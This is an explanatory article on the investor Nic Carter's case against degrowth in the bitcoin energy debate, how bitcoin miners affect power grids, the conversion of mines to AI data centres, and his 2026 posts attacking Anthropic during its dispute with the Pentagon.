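# Nic Carter on degrowth, energy abundance and fast AI development

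## Who Nic Carter is and what the dispute is about

Nic Carter is an American venture investor and essayist who became known in the early 2020s for defending bitcoin against the charge that it wastes electricity. As part of that defence, he attacked degrowth, the proposal that rich countries deliberately produce less and use less energy and fewer materials, for ecological and social reasons. He has since spoken in favour of developing artificial intelligence and against people who want to slow it down for safety reasons.

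Bitcoin and AI both run in warehouses full of computers that draw as much power as a town, and both have opponents who doubt that the world needs more of them. Whether Carter's case for bitcoin also works for AI depends on the objection. Complaints about electricity are much the same for both, but the bitcoin debate has no counterpart to the fear that AI may kill people.

### Career and stated principles

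Carter earned an undergraduate degree in philosophy from the University of St Andrews and a master's in finance from Edinburgh, according to SALT's *Nic Carter*. He then became the first cryptoasset analyst at Fidelity Investments, an American asset manager, according to *Nic Carter* on CoinDesk, a crypto news site for which he wrote columns. He also co-founded Coin Metrics, which supplies data on blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. Coin Metrics began in 2017 as an open-source project, according to Fidelity Digital Assets, and Fidelity Investments invested in its seed round.

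Carter's main job is as a general partner at Castle Island Ventures, a Boston firm that backs blockchain startups. He helps run its funds and pick its investments. In early 2022 the firm raised $250 million for its third fund, to invest in monetary networks, financial services and internet infrastructure, according to CoinDesk's *Nic Carter’s Castle Island Ventures Raises $250M for Third Crypto Fund* (2022). Carter co-hosts the firm's podcast, On The Brink.

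Carter (2020) describes his politics in *About*, a page on his personal website. He says he believes in freedom, free enterprise and "Lockean property rights", the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's doctrine that people come to own things through their labour, before any government recognises their ownership. He also writes that he invests in "anti-authoritarian technology", that the Bank Secrecy Act (the American law that makes banks report on their customers' transactions) is unconstitutional, and that private parties should once again issue currency. The page is dated May 2020, but Carter has added to it since then, as it mentions a story he broke in 2023.

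These principles are about money and the state. None of them concerns energy, economic growth or AI, and it isn't obvious that they settle anything about those subjects. A strict Lockean could object that a power station's smoke trespasses on the neighbours' land and bodies. So Carter's views on energy need separate arguments.

### Why bitcoin uses electricity

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger. Bitcoin mining is the computing work that determines who may add the next batch of transactions. A miner gathers pending transactions into a block, attaches an arbitrary number, and runs the block through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number. If the result is below a target, the block is valid and the miner collects a reward in bitcoin. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Nobody knows a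 shortcut, so miners win more often by making more guesses per second, which takes more machines and more power.

Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the target so that a new block keeps arriving roughly every ten minutes. If miners collectively double their machines, they soon use twice the electricity for the same number of coins. This expense protects the ledger, because anyone who wanted to rewrite it would have to redo the work faster than the honest miners do it.

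The price of bitcoin affects how much miners spend on electricity much more than the number of transactions does, because over time miners cannot spend more on electricity than they earn. Since April 2024 the reward has been 3.125 bitcoin a block, or 450 bitcoin a day at 144 blocks a day. At an illustrative price of $100,000 a coin, miners would earn $45 million a day, excluding transaction fees. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 900 million kilowatt-hours, a steady draw of 37.5 gigawatts. Actual use is well below this ceiling because miners also pay for chips and buildings. The ceiling rises and falls with the price of bitcoin, and it halves about every four years, when the reward does, unless a higher price makes up the difference. More efficient chips do not lower it, because competing miners buy more of them.

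In *The Degrowth of Bitcoin*, a Bitcoin Magazine essay from around 2022, Margot Paez, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, estimated that the Bitcoin network used less than half a percent of the world's electricity. That is also roughly what a small country uses. Both descriptions are correct, and people tend to pick the one that suits them.

Mining is unusual among consumers of power because each guess is independent of the one before, so a miner who switches off for an hour loses an hour's income but no half-finished work. That makes mining a flexible load, an electricity user that can cut its consumption quickly when supply is short. Defenders of mining rely heavily on this argument. It is less clear whether it applies to AI, because an operator who has filled a building with expensive AI chips and promised customers the use of them loses much more by switching off.

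### What degrowth is, and what it is not

Paez's essay is also useful because she is a degrowth advocate and explains what she means by the term. In Bitcoin Magazine she describes a broad movement of people who want the wealthiest countries to reduce their total energy consumption while poorer countries raise theirs, until both reach a steady-state economy that stays within what the planet can sustain. She also wants to get rid of things such as wasteful consumerism and pointless jobs, and says that such an economy would have to reduce inequality of every kind to last. The argument is that energy use and environmental damage rise together, and that endless economic growth drives both.

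Critics often call degrowth neo-Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the economist who thought population would outgrow the food supply. The label covers anyone who believes that resource limits require curbs on population or consumption. Paez's argument fits the label because it calls for curbs on consumption, but it doesn't call for limits on population.

Paez supports bitcoin, which may surprise a reader who comes to degrowth through Carter. She thinks an economy without growth needs money that nobody can inflate, and bitcoin's software caps the supply at 21 million coins. She concedes that mining will use more power for some time but expects it to level off as competition increases. Parts of her case are weak. She argues from the conservation of energy to bitcoin's fixed supply, but the cap is a rule in a program and has nothing to do with thermodynamics. Her views on money are also not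 settled doctrine among degrowth writers, the best known of whom are the anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis. Still, her essay shows that a person can hold degrowth views and support bitcoin, so Carter chose to argue against degrowth when defending bitcoin did not strictly require it.

Arguments about a data centre's power use can easily confuse degrowth with three other positions. Green growth is the view that output can keep rising while environmental damage falls. ESG investing means choosing investments by environmental, social and governance criteria, which don't include the size of the economy. For example, a fund might refuse to invest in a miner that burns coal but buy shares in one that uses solar power. Ordinary environmental regulation limits specific harms, such as sulphur from chimneys, and otherwise leaves production free to grow.

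The disagreement between degrowth and green growth comes down to a small piece of arithmetic:

total damage = output × damage per unit of output

Halving carbon emissions in ten years means cutting them by 6.7% a year. To do that, emissions per unit of output have to fall by about 8.5% a year if output grows by 2% a year, or by about 4.8% if it shrinks by 2%. Advocates of green growth think the higher rate is achievable, or that shrinking output would do more harm than it prevents. Advocates of degrowth think nobody will sustain that rate for long enough. Even the shrinking economy needs rapid technical improvement, so degrowth would still require building clean power stations.

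If a bitcoin mine in a rich country ran entirely on new solar panels built for it, the regulator would have little to complain about, the ESG fund could count its environmental criterion as met, and the green-growth economist would be pleased. Of the four, only the degrowth advocate would still question whether a rich country should use the extra energy and materials at all. Someone who dislikes bitcoin's emissions may hold any of these positions, and an argument against degrowth answers only one of them.

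### The dispute over AI

AI doom is the view that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its most prominent statement is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called the title self-explanatory. AI safety is a wider field that includes many people who work on making AI systems reliable but don't expect a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in the subtitle of his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

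Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its members want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible, and they use "decel", short for decelerationist, as an insult for someone who wants to slow it. On his website, Carter describes himself as a converted Catholic, a naturalized citizen and not a "Bitcoin Maximalist" (someone who thinks bitcoin is the only cryptocurrency worth having). He does not call himself e/acc there, but that is weak evidence of whether he identifies with the movement, since people leave a lot out of a short biography.

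The AI dispute and the degrowth dispute overlap only on the demand for electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares would object just as much to a dangerous AI that used very little power, while a degrowth advocate can object to a data centre even if the AI it runs is harmless.

### Financial interests

Carter discloses nearly fifty personal investments in startups and funds, without dates or amounts. Two of them are directly relevant to both disputes.

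CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner called Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025) and listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025. Its customers, which include AI laboratories, mostly sign multi-year contracts and pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave had 10 data centres with about 70 megawatts of active power at the end of 2023, and 43 with over 850 megawatts two years later. Annual revenue rose from $229 million to $5.1 billion in the same period, though the company lost $1.2 billion in 2025. It aims to have more than 8 gigawatts by 2030.

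Lancium develops sites for big electricity users in Texas. In September 2021 it announced a 325-megawatt bitcoin mining centre at Fort Stockton that would run as a "controllable load resource", a consumer whose demand can go up or down to help balance the grid (Lancium, 2021). The company picks places where wind and solar farms often produce more power than the transmission lines can carry. CoinDesk (2021) reported that Lancium had over 2,000 megawatts in development. EnergyTech reported that the company also expected bitcoin miners among its partners at a second campus, in Abilene.

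The data-centre builder Crusoe (2024) then announced a 200-megawatt AI centre on the Abilene campus, and Crusoe (2025) enlarged the plan to eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. According to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Lancium*, Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, while Crusoe leases the land and puts up the buildings. Eight of them serve Oracle and OpenAI, and two more serve Microsoft.

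Both companies moved from crypto towards AI, so anyone who invested in their crypto days would have seen a stake in cheap power for bitcoin become a stake in cheap power for AI. It is unclear whether Carter invested that early, because the dates are missing. Through Castle Island, he also has an interest in the reputation of crypto as a whole.

Carter's financial interest in Bitcoin mining matters when readers have to take his word for something. It doesn't matter when a stranger can check an argument's premises and the conclusion follows from them. A person's assertion is evidence only to the extent that he would be less likely to make it if it were false. Someone with money in mining has a reason to call it good for the grid whether or not it is, so his assertion alone is weak evidence. Financial interest can also affect which true facts a writer includes in an essay, so it makes sense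 to look for inconvenient ones he may have left out.

None of this shows that Carter is insincere. He may well have bought the shares because he already believed the argument. The financial interest is even less straightforward on AI doom, because a CoreWeave shareholder would lose money if governments restricted AI but would gain nothing from AI that killed people, himself included.

### The record of Carter's views

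Carter's views on energy are well documented in long signed essays that give figures and name opponents. The most relevant here is a March 2022 CoinDesk essay that argues directly against degrowth. A March 2021 essay answers a column by the economist Noah Smith. On his website, Carter describes it as an "extremely deep dive" into the Chinese and American grids in search of surplus power that mining could use without taking it from anyone else. An April 2021 essay rebuts a *New York Times* article point by point. In its title, Carter accuses the article of "Climate Lysenkoism", a reference to the Soviet agronomist whose bogus biology the state enforced. The tone is combative, but readers can check essays like these line by line.

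Carter's material on AI is mostly podcast appearances and short posts on the social network X. *Podcasts and Video*, his incomplete list of appearances on other people's shows, includes at least eight titles on bitcoin's energy use or environmental record, all from May 2020 to October 2022. One title, "AI Will Displace Every Job", from June 2024, mentions AI. A later copy of the essay list, which includes pieces from the summer and autumn of 2025, shows him writing at length about stablecoins (digital tokens that hold a fixed value, usually a dollar), banking and American politics.

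Podcasts and posts are evidence of what a person thinks, but they need more careful reading than an essay. Speakers exaggerate and answer whatever the host asks, and a two-line post may be a joke. The 2024 episode title also needs care, because hosts usually write the titles, and a person who predicts that AI will take every job may want that to happen sooner, want it to happen later, or dread it.

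## The argument against degrowth in the bitcoin energy debate

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and energy prices, already high, jumped. Less than a month later Carter (2022), in *Crypto Mining, the Energy Crisis and the End of ESG*, argued that the war had made the debate over bitcoin's electricity irrelevant. He wrote a polemic and didn't set out its logic in steps, but it amounts to roughly this:

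1. A country without secure energy cannot keep its sovereignty, run its industry or feed its people.
2. Green politicians in Germany, and President Biden in the United States, gave that security up.
3. People who buy something that takes energy to make owe nobody a moral justification for the energy.
4. Bitcoin is such a thing, because people need money that no government controls.
5. Bitcoin miners make it easier to build a large and cleaner grid.
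6. So the United States should pursue energy abundance, with shale as well as nuclear power, and let the miners work.

Carter's energy security argument for bitcoin depends on whether miners help the grid. If they don't, an energy shortage would seem to be a reason to stop mining. Kosovo banned mining in January 2022 because the country was short of electricity.

Carter mentions degrowth by name only once, near the end, where he tells readers to abandon "neo-Malthusian ideas of de-growth or energy shame". He doesn't name or quote any degrowth writers. He criticizes the Greens, the Biden administration and ESG investing.

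### Energy security and the German example

Carter held these views before the war. In *Bitcoin Is Freedom*, an interview with Pysh (2022) seven weeks before the invasion, he predicted more energy crises because political pressure had held back investment in energy, especially in oil and gas. The war then showed the danger of depending on a hostile supplier. Germany had bought more than half of its gas from Russia in 2021, and Carter told the podcaster McCormack in *Bitcoin's Clean Energy Revolution with Nic Carter & Troy Cross* that this dependence was why Germany would not join the full American sanctions.

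The Greens are harder to blame. They were in the German government that first legislated to close the country's nuclear plants, but they left office in 2005 and returned only in December 2021. In between, Angela Merkel's conservative-led governments sped up the closures after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and backed Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia that the Greens opposed.

Carter also writes that Germany's attempt to run on wind and sun increased its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. He gives no figures or dates. German power stations emitted roughly 760 grams per kilowatt-hour in 1990 and under 400 in 2020. Carbon intensity rose in 2021, when the wind was weak and expensive gas brought coal plants back. Carter's claim is therefore true of the year before his essay but not of the transition as a whole. A week later he told McCormack that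 German carbon intensity "has not really declined", a weaker claim that is still wrong over any long period.

Carter could make a better argument. Wind and solar plants need backup when the weather is bad, and in Germany that was mostly coal and gas. If Germany had kept its reactors, it would have burned less of both. This is a good case against closing nuclear plants, but it doesn't show that building wind farms raised emissions.

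Carter wants the United States to become an energy exporter "once again", but it had already exported more energy than it imported every year since 2019. It did still import more crude oil than it sold. Carter also criticises Biden for cancelling the Keystone XL pipeline, but the pipeline was not due to open until 2023.

Carter's proposals are milder than his tone. He wants a decarbonised grid with plenty of nuclear power, "on a timeline that makes sense", and near the end of the essay he calls for a grid that is "responsibly renewable". In a Twitter thread that January, he wrote that climate change is real and that people should worry about carbon emissions. He favoured a mix of nuclear, hydro, some renewables and some fossil fuels. That puts him close to green growth. But he doesn't say what timeline would make sense, so readers can't tell whether his plan would cut emissions by 7% a year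 or by 1%.

### Gold, and whether energy use needs a moral licence

Carter's main analogy is with gold. After the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed rate in the 1970s, the price rose from $35 an ounce to $675, and mining companies spent more resources digging it up. Carter argues that a gold owner need not feel ashamed of the emissions, any more than someone who relies on steel or copper, and that bitcoin is no different. It is intangible, but so are domain names and most shares. (He also says that gold production increased dramatically. World output in fact fell during the 1970s, partly because South African mines turned to poorer ore that the high price had made worth digging. The boom came in the 1980s.)

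Buying bitcoin shows that the coin is worth at least its price to the buyer, but doesn't measure the costs to everyone else. A megawatt-hour of coal power releases about a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the US government at the time put the damage from a tonne at $51. A miner who bought that megawatt-hour for $50 would have paid about half of its full cost. The same is true of steel and gold, so Carter is right that bitcoin deserves no special blame, but it follows that buyers of all three should pay for the damage.

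Elsewhere Carter seems to accept most of this. In the January thread he called mining with coal "morally blameworthy", because miners can choose where to get their power. He came close to asking for a moral licence in an article for *Harvard Business Review*, where he wrote that it was up to the crypto community to show that bitcoin's value to society is worth the resources it takes.

He was more conciliatory still on 28 March 2022, when McCormack interviewed him with the philosopher Troy Cross. A week earlier, in the essay, he had told readers to leave "these broken ESG ideas" behind. Cross and a colleague, Andrew Bailey, had proposed that anyone who owns 1% of all bitcoin should pay for 1% of all mining, using clean power. The network then issued 900 coins a day. If the owner's machines won 9 of them, only 891 would be left for everyone else, which would reduce dirty miners' income. Carter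 called the proposal the best new idea he had seen on the subject. He criticised a coal-burning mine in Hardin, Montana, and said that miners have "a bit of an obligation" to operate as sustainably as possible. He also wanted to win over large asset managers who liked bitcoin but worried about its emissions.

The economics blogger JP Koning accused Carter of the broken window fallacy on his blog, Moneyness (2022). In the original story, a boy breaks a shop window and onlookers are pleased that the glazier has work, forgetting that the shopkeeper would have spent the money on something else. If bitcoin is useless, praising it for paying for wind farms is the same mistake. Carter replied that he had never based his case on wind farms. He wrote that mining is good because it lets people who don't trust each other agree on a ledger without a state, and that the help to the grid is a bonus. This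 answers the charge, but it means that the help to the grid cannot justify mining to someone who thinks bitcoin is worthless.

### The exchange with Noah Smith

A year earlier, Carter had used the gold comparison against Noah Smith, an economist who owned bitcoin and wanted its price to rise. Smith had written in Bloomberg that mining uses more electricity and chips as the price goes up. Carter answered that gold mining does the same. In Noahpinion's *Bitcoin mining and resource use*, Smith agreed, but distinguished extracting an asset from storing it. Once gold is in a vault, guarding it costs about the same at $2,000 an ounce as at $200. Bitcoin mining both creates new coins and protects existing ones, so owners have to keep paying for it, and they pay more as the price rises.

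Smith's distinction is a good one and weakens the analogy, but he overstated the trend by leaving out the halving of the mining reward every four years. When he wrote, miners earned 900 coins a day at $59,000, or $53 million. In May 2025 they earned 450 coins a day at about $100,000, or $45 million. Miners had less to spend on power even though the price had risen by 70%.

Smith also suggested changing the software, for example to proof of stake, in which people who put up coins as a deposit take turns adding blocks and nobody has to use electricity on guesses. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to it in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. Carter had objected before the switch, telling Pysh that exchanges holding their customers' coins would gain power over the network, much as large shareholders control a company. So a blockchain can run on very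 little electricity. Bitcoin uses more to maintain a particular kind of independence, and how much that independence is worth is a political judgement.

### How miners could help a grid

Electricity is hard to move and expensive to store. Carter told McCormack that on a sunny, windy day in West Texas, generators could produce 35 gigawatts, while local customers needed 5 and the transmission lines to the rest of the state could carry 12. That left 18 gigawatts without a buyer, and the local price fell to zero or below. A miner next to a wind farm can buy some of this stranded power, which increases the farm's revenue and gives investors a reason to build more farms.

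Bitcoin miners switch off when power is scarce because running would lose them money. Carter refers readers to Bitcoin Magazine's *Miners Are The Optimal Buyers* for the details. According to the article, the best mining machines stopped breaking even in February 2021 once electricity cost more than $480 a megawatt-hour, and the Texas price reached $9,000 that month. A customer who ran all year paid an average of $178 a megawatt-hour, while one who avoided the most expensive 5% of hours paid $25. Those hours must have averaged about $3,100, well above the miners' break-even price.

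The grid operator also pays some customers to be ready to cut their power use. In Texas a "controllable load resource" must be able to cut the required amount of demand by 70% within 16 seconds, and no type of consumer qualified before bitcoin miners did. Koning had pointed out that many industries can interrupt their use of power. Carter answered that aluminium smelters can pause only briefly, paper mills are either on or off, and nobody can move a neighbourhood next to a wind farm. He is right about the fastest services, but many other customers provide the slower ones, including universities, as even the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *The Absurdity of the NYT's Latest Bitcoin Hit Piece* acknowledges.

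Miners do switch off. During a heatwave in August 2023, the Texas miner Riot received $31.7 million in credits for cutting its power use or selling power back, several times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. Other electricity customers ultimately pay for these credits, as they would for any insurance.

There are limits to how much this can do. The winter storm of February 2021 knocked out about 50 gigawatts of Texas generation, and Carter conceded to McCormack that bitcoin, with 15 gigawatts worldwide, couldn't have fixed that. (The climate writer Joshi, in *Bitcoin is a mouth hungry for fossil fuels*, reported that Carter had blamed the blackouts mainly on wind farms. By 2022 Carter agreed that the equipment had not been properly prepared for cold.)

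The effect on emissions is much more doubtful than the effect on blackouts. In 2021 the Texas price was above $100 in only 5% of hours. A miner who stops at $480 therefore runs nearly all the time, including many hours when gas plants supply the extra power. Carter acknowledged to McCormack that a mine beside a wind farm draws on the ordinary grid when the wind drops.

The case for lower emissions therefore depends on investors building new wind and solar plants. Bitcoin Magazine cites a model of the Texas grid by the engineers Joshua Rhodes and Thomas Deetjen, who added 5 gigawatts of flexible data centres to it. In the model, the data centres consumed 35.5 million megawatt-hours a year and led investors to add wind and solar plants producing 39.5 million. If investors built a tenth less than the model predicts, the data centres would use all of the extra clean power.

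Measurements from real mines are less favourable. In *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2025) located the 34 largest American mines and estimated which power plants generated more electricity because of them. The mines used 32.3 terawatt-hours over a year from mid-2022, 85% of it from fossil fuels. For its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2025) surveyed firms with about half of the world's mining power and found that 52% of their electricity came from renewable or nuclear sources.

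The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose a mine contracts for hydroelectric power that used to supply a town, and the town now gets its power from gas. The survey would count the mine as clean, while Guidi and colleagues would count the gas. Their method is better for judging whether mining adds to emissions. But they studied a single year, so they could not capture wind farms that investors might build later because miners had improved the returns. Carter's long-run claim therefore remains unproven, and the short-run evidence is against it.

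### What the miners built

Carter estimated that bitcoin drew about 15 gigawatts worldwide, which comes to 131 terawatt-hours a year. That is close to the 128 terawatt-hours that Joshi had quoted from Cambridge University a year earlier. The environmental group NRDC, in a letter to the White House science office, put the figure at 204 terawatt-hours. About 40% of Carter's total, or 6 gigawatts, was in the United States.

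Miners there were planning to add 30 to 40 gigawatts within two or three years, five to nearly seven times their existing capacity. Carter added the caveat "if the predictions of miners are to be believed", and the predictions turned out to be wrong. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration identified mining sites able to draw about 10 gigawatts. The geographer Howson (2025), in *While Bitcoin Fuels World Leaders' Ambitions*, compared the entire network's energy use to Poland's. Poland uses roughly 170 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 19 gigawatts, so all the bitcoin mines in the world drew less than the planned American expansion.

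Bitcoin lost more than half its value in 2022, and Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy that December. This casts doubt on the claim that miners give renewable developers a dependable buyer. A wind farm has to earn money for 25 years, but a miner's ability to pay for its power depends on the price of bitcoin.

### Joshi's and Howson's objections

Joshi denies that any renewable power is spare. If a wind farm produces more than its neighbours can use, he argues, someone should store the surplus, make hydrogen with it or build a line to a city, where it would replace coal and gas. He also argues that rising demand helps fossil fuel companies, and that miners who buy stranded power weaken the incentive to put it to these other uses.

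Carter doesn't seem to have answered Joshi by name, but he did answer the argument. New transmission lines take years, and he told McCormack that miners can keep a wind farm in business until the line arrives and then perhaps move on. He also expects the sites to be useful later for making hydrogen or for other kinds of computing. This is reasonable for a remote site with a line on the way, but it doesn't cover a mine that stays connected to the grid and runs 85% of the time. *Is bitcoin driving a green transformation, or fueling a mirage?*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, raises the further problem that cheaper surplus power lets miners run more machines. If miners have $45 million a day to spend, halving the price of power from 5 cents a kilowatt-hour to 2.5 doubles the most they can use, from 37.5 gigawatts to 75.

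Howson objects to bitcoin itself. He attributes nearly 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to it, says that Texas miners rely mainly on gas and coal, and compares the trade in bitcoin to the trade in rhino horn. Some of his evidence is weak. He compares the energy used for a bitcoin payment with that used for a Visa payment, although mining would use about as much power on a day when nobody made any payments. His emissions figure is also more than double the Cambridge centre's estimate of about 40 million tonnes. In the 2022 essay, Carter answers this kind of critic by pointing to the $50 million in crypto donations that helped Ukraine resist the invasion and to ordinary Russians cut off from foreign banks. These uses are real, but whether they are worth 40 or 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide is a question about bitcoin in particular, and an argument for energy abundance doesn't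 settle it.

### Who in this debate wants degrowth

Few of Carter's opponents advocate degrowth. The German Greens campaigned in 2021 on an extra €50 billion a year of public investment, much of it for new infrastructure. They disagree with Carter about nuclear power and speed. ESG investors fit the label even less well, since Carter himself described large asset managers who wanted to buy bitcoin and needed a way to account for the emissions. Earthjustice's *The Energy Bomb* (2022) objects to mining because it makes it harder to give up fossil fuels and meet the Paris climate goals. Joshi comes closest when he writes of an "energy constrained world", but he too wants more wind and solar power to replace coal.

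Carter argued most directly against degrowth in the interview with McCormack. He said its supporters want energy to be expensive, and that with petrol at $5 a gallon Americans could see what that meant, especially for the poor. He added that Western countries that grew rich on fossil fuels were now telling India not to use them. The point about India doesn't apply to the degrowth position that Margot Paez defends, which leaves poorer countries room to use more energy. The point about prices is stronger, because a government that made energy expensive on purpose would have to compensate people on low incomes and then win an election.

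Paez, who supports both degrowth and bitcoin, comes up in the same conversation. She wanted to study whether mining helps the Texas grid take on more renewable power, and McCormack said he had helped find the money for it.

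## What Carter has said about AI

In 2022, Carter predicted that bitcoin mining sites could later serve other "location-agnostic computing", meaning work that customers can send to any building with enough power and a data connection. This remark connects his energy argument to AI, although it doesn't mention AI. It is in his own words, and anyone can check the prediction against events. In March 2026, he attacked the AI company Anthropic in posts on X. Those are also his own words, but they are short and come from an aggregator, so they may have lost their context. The weakest evidence is the producers' brief summaries of two podcast interviews he gave about AI in June 2024.

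### Mines that became AI data centres

Carter's prediction came true within about three years. In June 2024 Core Scientific, the miner that had filed for bankruptcy 18 months earlier, agreed to house 200 megawatts of CoreWeave's AI computers for 12 years and expected to earn $3.5 billion. That is about $1.5 million a year per megawatt, and CoreWeave supplies the chips and pays for the electricity. Mining brings in much less per megawatt. In May 2025 the world's miners together earned about $45 million a day. If they drew 19 gigawatts, as Howson's comparison with Poland implies, that was about $100 per megawatt-hour, or less than $900,000 a year per megawatt, and they had to pay for machines and power out of it.

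Other crypto miners also turned to AI computing. In April 2025 a CoinDesk podcast discussed a $4.5 billion deal in which the crypto firm Galaxy leased part of its Helios mine in West Texas to CoreWeave, in which Carter has a stake. That November, Microsoft agreed to pay the miner IREN $9.7 billion over five years for AI computing, and Bitfarms announced that it would stop mining by 2027.

AI companies want the miners' grid connections, which can take years to obtain. The buildings were of little use to them. A bitcoin mine can be a shed with large fans, whereas AI chips need liquid cooling, backup power and fast fibre, and Galaxy borrowed $1.4 billion to rebuild the first part of Helios. Fred Thiel, the head of the mining company Marathon, discussed the rising value of "powered land" in The Pomp Podcast's *Largest Bitcoin Miner Predicts Next Bitcoin Bull Run*. He expects most of the long-term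 value to go to companies that control energy and infrastructure, as his does.

So Carter was right about the sites, but the conversions undermine another part of his argument. He had told McCormack that a miner could keep a remote wind farm in business until a transmission line arrived, and then perhaps move on. A data centre with a 15-year lease stays put, and the miners may be the ones who move. A guest on a Blockspace Media podcast compared the conversions to China's 2021 mining ban, which drove miners abroad, and expects mining to relocate again. If he is right, AI's electricity use adds to bitcoin's, because moving doesn't change how much miners can spend on power.

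### Whether AI can switch off when power is short

A miner who takes in $100 per megawatt-hour switches off when power costs more than that. CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was $5.1 billion. Even if it had used its full year-end capacity of 850 megawatts all year, which it did not, that would be more than $680 per megawatt-hour. CoreWeave would save money by switching off only if power cost about seven times the miner's limit, and power in Texas seldom costs that much.

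Operators can also make data centres flexible without relying on price, though. Training an AI model takes weeks, and the software saves its progress at intervals, so a pause loses only the work done since the last save. Chatbot users won't wait for more power to become available, but an operator can often send their questions to a data centre in another region. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the service within agreed limits. By comparison, a bitcoin mine can shed nearly all of its demand in seconds.

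A modest cut in electricity use at the right time may be enough to prevent blackouts. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that existing American power systems could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could otherwise use in a year. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

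Carter's claim about cleaner power requires more than shutting down in emergencies, because it depends on computers that use spare wind power and stop when the wind does. An AI data centre keeps running on calm nights, when its power often comes from gas. Guidi and colleagues' finding that American mines ran mostly on fossil power is therefore a more serious warning for AI than for bitcoin. But AI companies have more money to spend on a remedy. They can sign long contracts for nuclear power, which Carter already favours and which suits customers that need power constantly.

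### From cheap power to fast AI

Carter's energy essays contain no argument for developing AI quickly, but it is possible to build one by extending his premises. In the first four steps, the comparison with energy or bitcoin is Carter's and the claim about AI is an extension. The last step is entirely an extension:

1. A country that depends on a rival for its AI cannot keep its sovereignty, any more than one without secure energy can.
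2. People who pay for AI owe nobody a moral justification for the energy it takes, any more than bitcoin's users do.
3. AI data centres next to remote wind farms help to pay for a larger and cleaner grid, as bitcoin mines do.
4. So the United States should make energy plentiful and let AI companies build data centres, just as it should let miners work.
5. So AI companies should develop AI as fast as they can.

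The second step also applies to AI, with the same weakness as before, which is the damage that buyers don't pay for. The third step is weaker for AI than for mining, for the reasons above, but the fourth doesn't really depend on it. If AI is useful enough, a country can decide to build power stations for it even though the data centres don't help the grid.

Step 5 doesn't follow from steps 1 to 4. Plentiful electricity removes one obstacle to building AI but doesn't affect the others. A government could accept steps 1 to 4 and approve a dozen reactors for data centres, yet still require companies to test each model before release. The sovereignty premise doesn't establish step 5 either, because it only supports staying level with a rival or a little ahead. A country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to be more cautious. To reach step 5, Carter would need a further premise that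 the bitcoin debate never required, namely that going faster does not add risks large enough to outweigh the benefits.

### The posts about Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people who had left OpenAI over safety founded the company in 2021, and in late 2024 it became the first major AI company to agree to work on the American military's classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled because the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said neither use had ever been part of its contracts.

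In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A source quoted in Albergotti's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026) said he meant Anthropic. In February the administration barred federal agencies from contracting with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. That label keeps a firm's products out of military contractors' defence work. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) says the United States had previously reserved the label for adversaries and had never applied it to an American company.

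That month Carter called Anthropic a liability and mocked "AI safety" staff as commissars, the political officers who monitored Soviet commanders for the Communist Party. He had drawn on Soviet history before, when he accused *The New York Times* of "Climate Lysenkoism". In both cases he was accusing ideologues of taking over work that belongs to experts.

The first post has a serious argument behind it. A general who plans an operation around a model has to know that the supplier won't withdraw it halfway through because someone in San Francisco reads the contract differently. Voters can remove the politicians who command the army, but not Anthropic's staff. The commissar comparison is weaker. The newsletter that reported the designation also reported that Anthropic had just dropped one of its core safety commitments, which a company run by its ideologues would be unlikely to do. The American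 Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand* attacked the company from nearly the opposite direction, arguing that the quarrel distracted people from how the military was already using Claude.

Anthropic's defenders mostly objected to the punishment. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from someone else, and it was already adding Grok, a rival model. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, called the designation "legally dubious" and criticised industry leaders for keeping quiet, though Microsoft supported Anthropic in court after it sued, as did a group of employees from OpenAI and Google. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that if the government punishes a company for setting limits, other companies will learn that "responsibility is a liability",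 whereas Carter uses the word "liability" to make the opposite point.

In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel order. The hostility continued into September. On the 16th, an X account linked to the department posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur (2026) in *P(doom)*. Effective altruism is a charitable movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety.

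### Whether the posts fit Carter's distrust of the state

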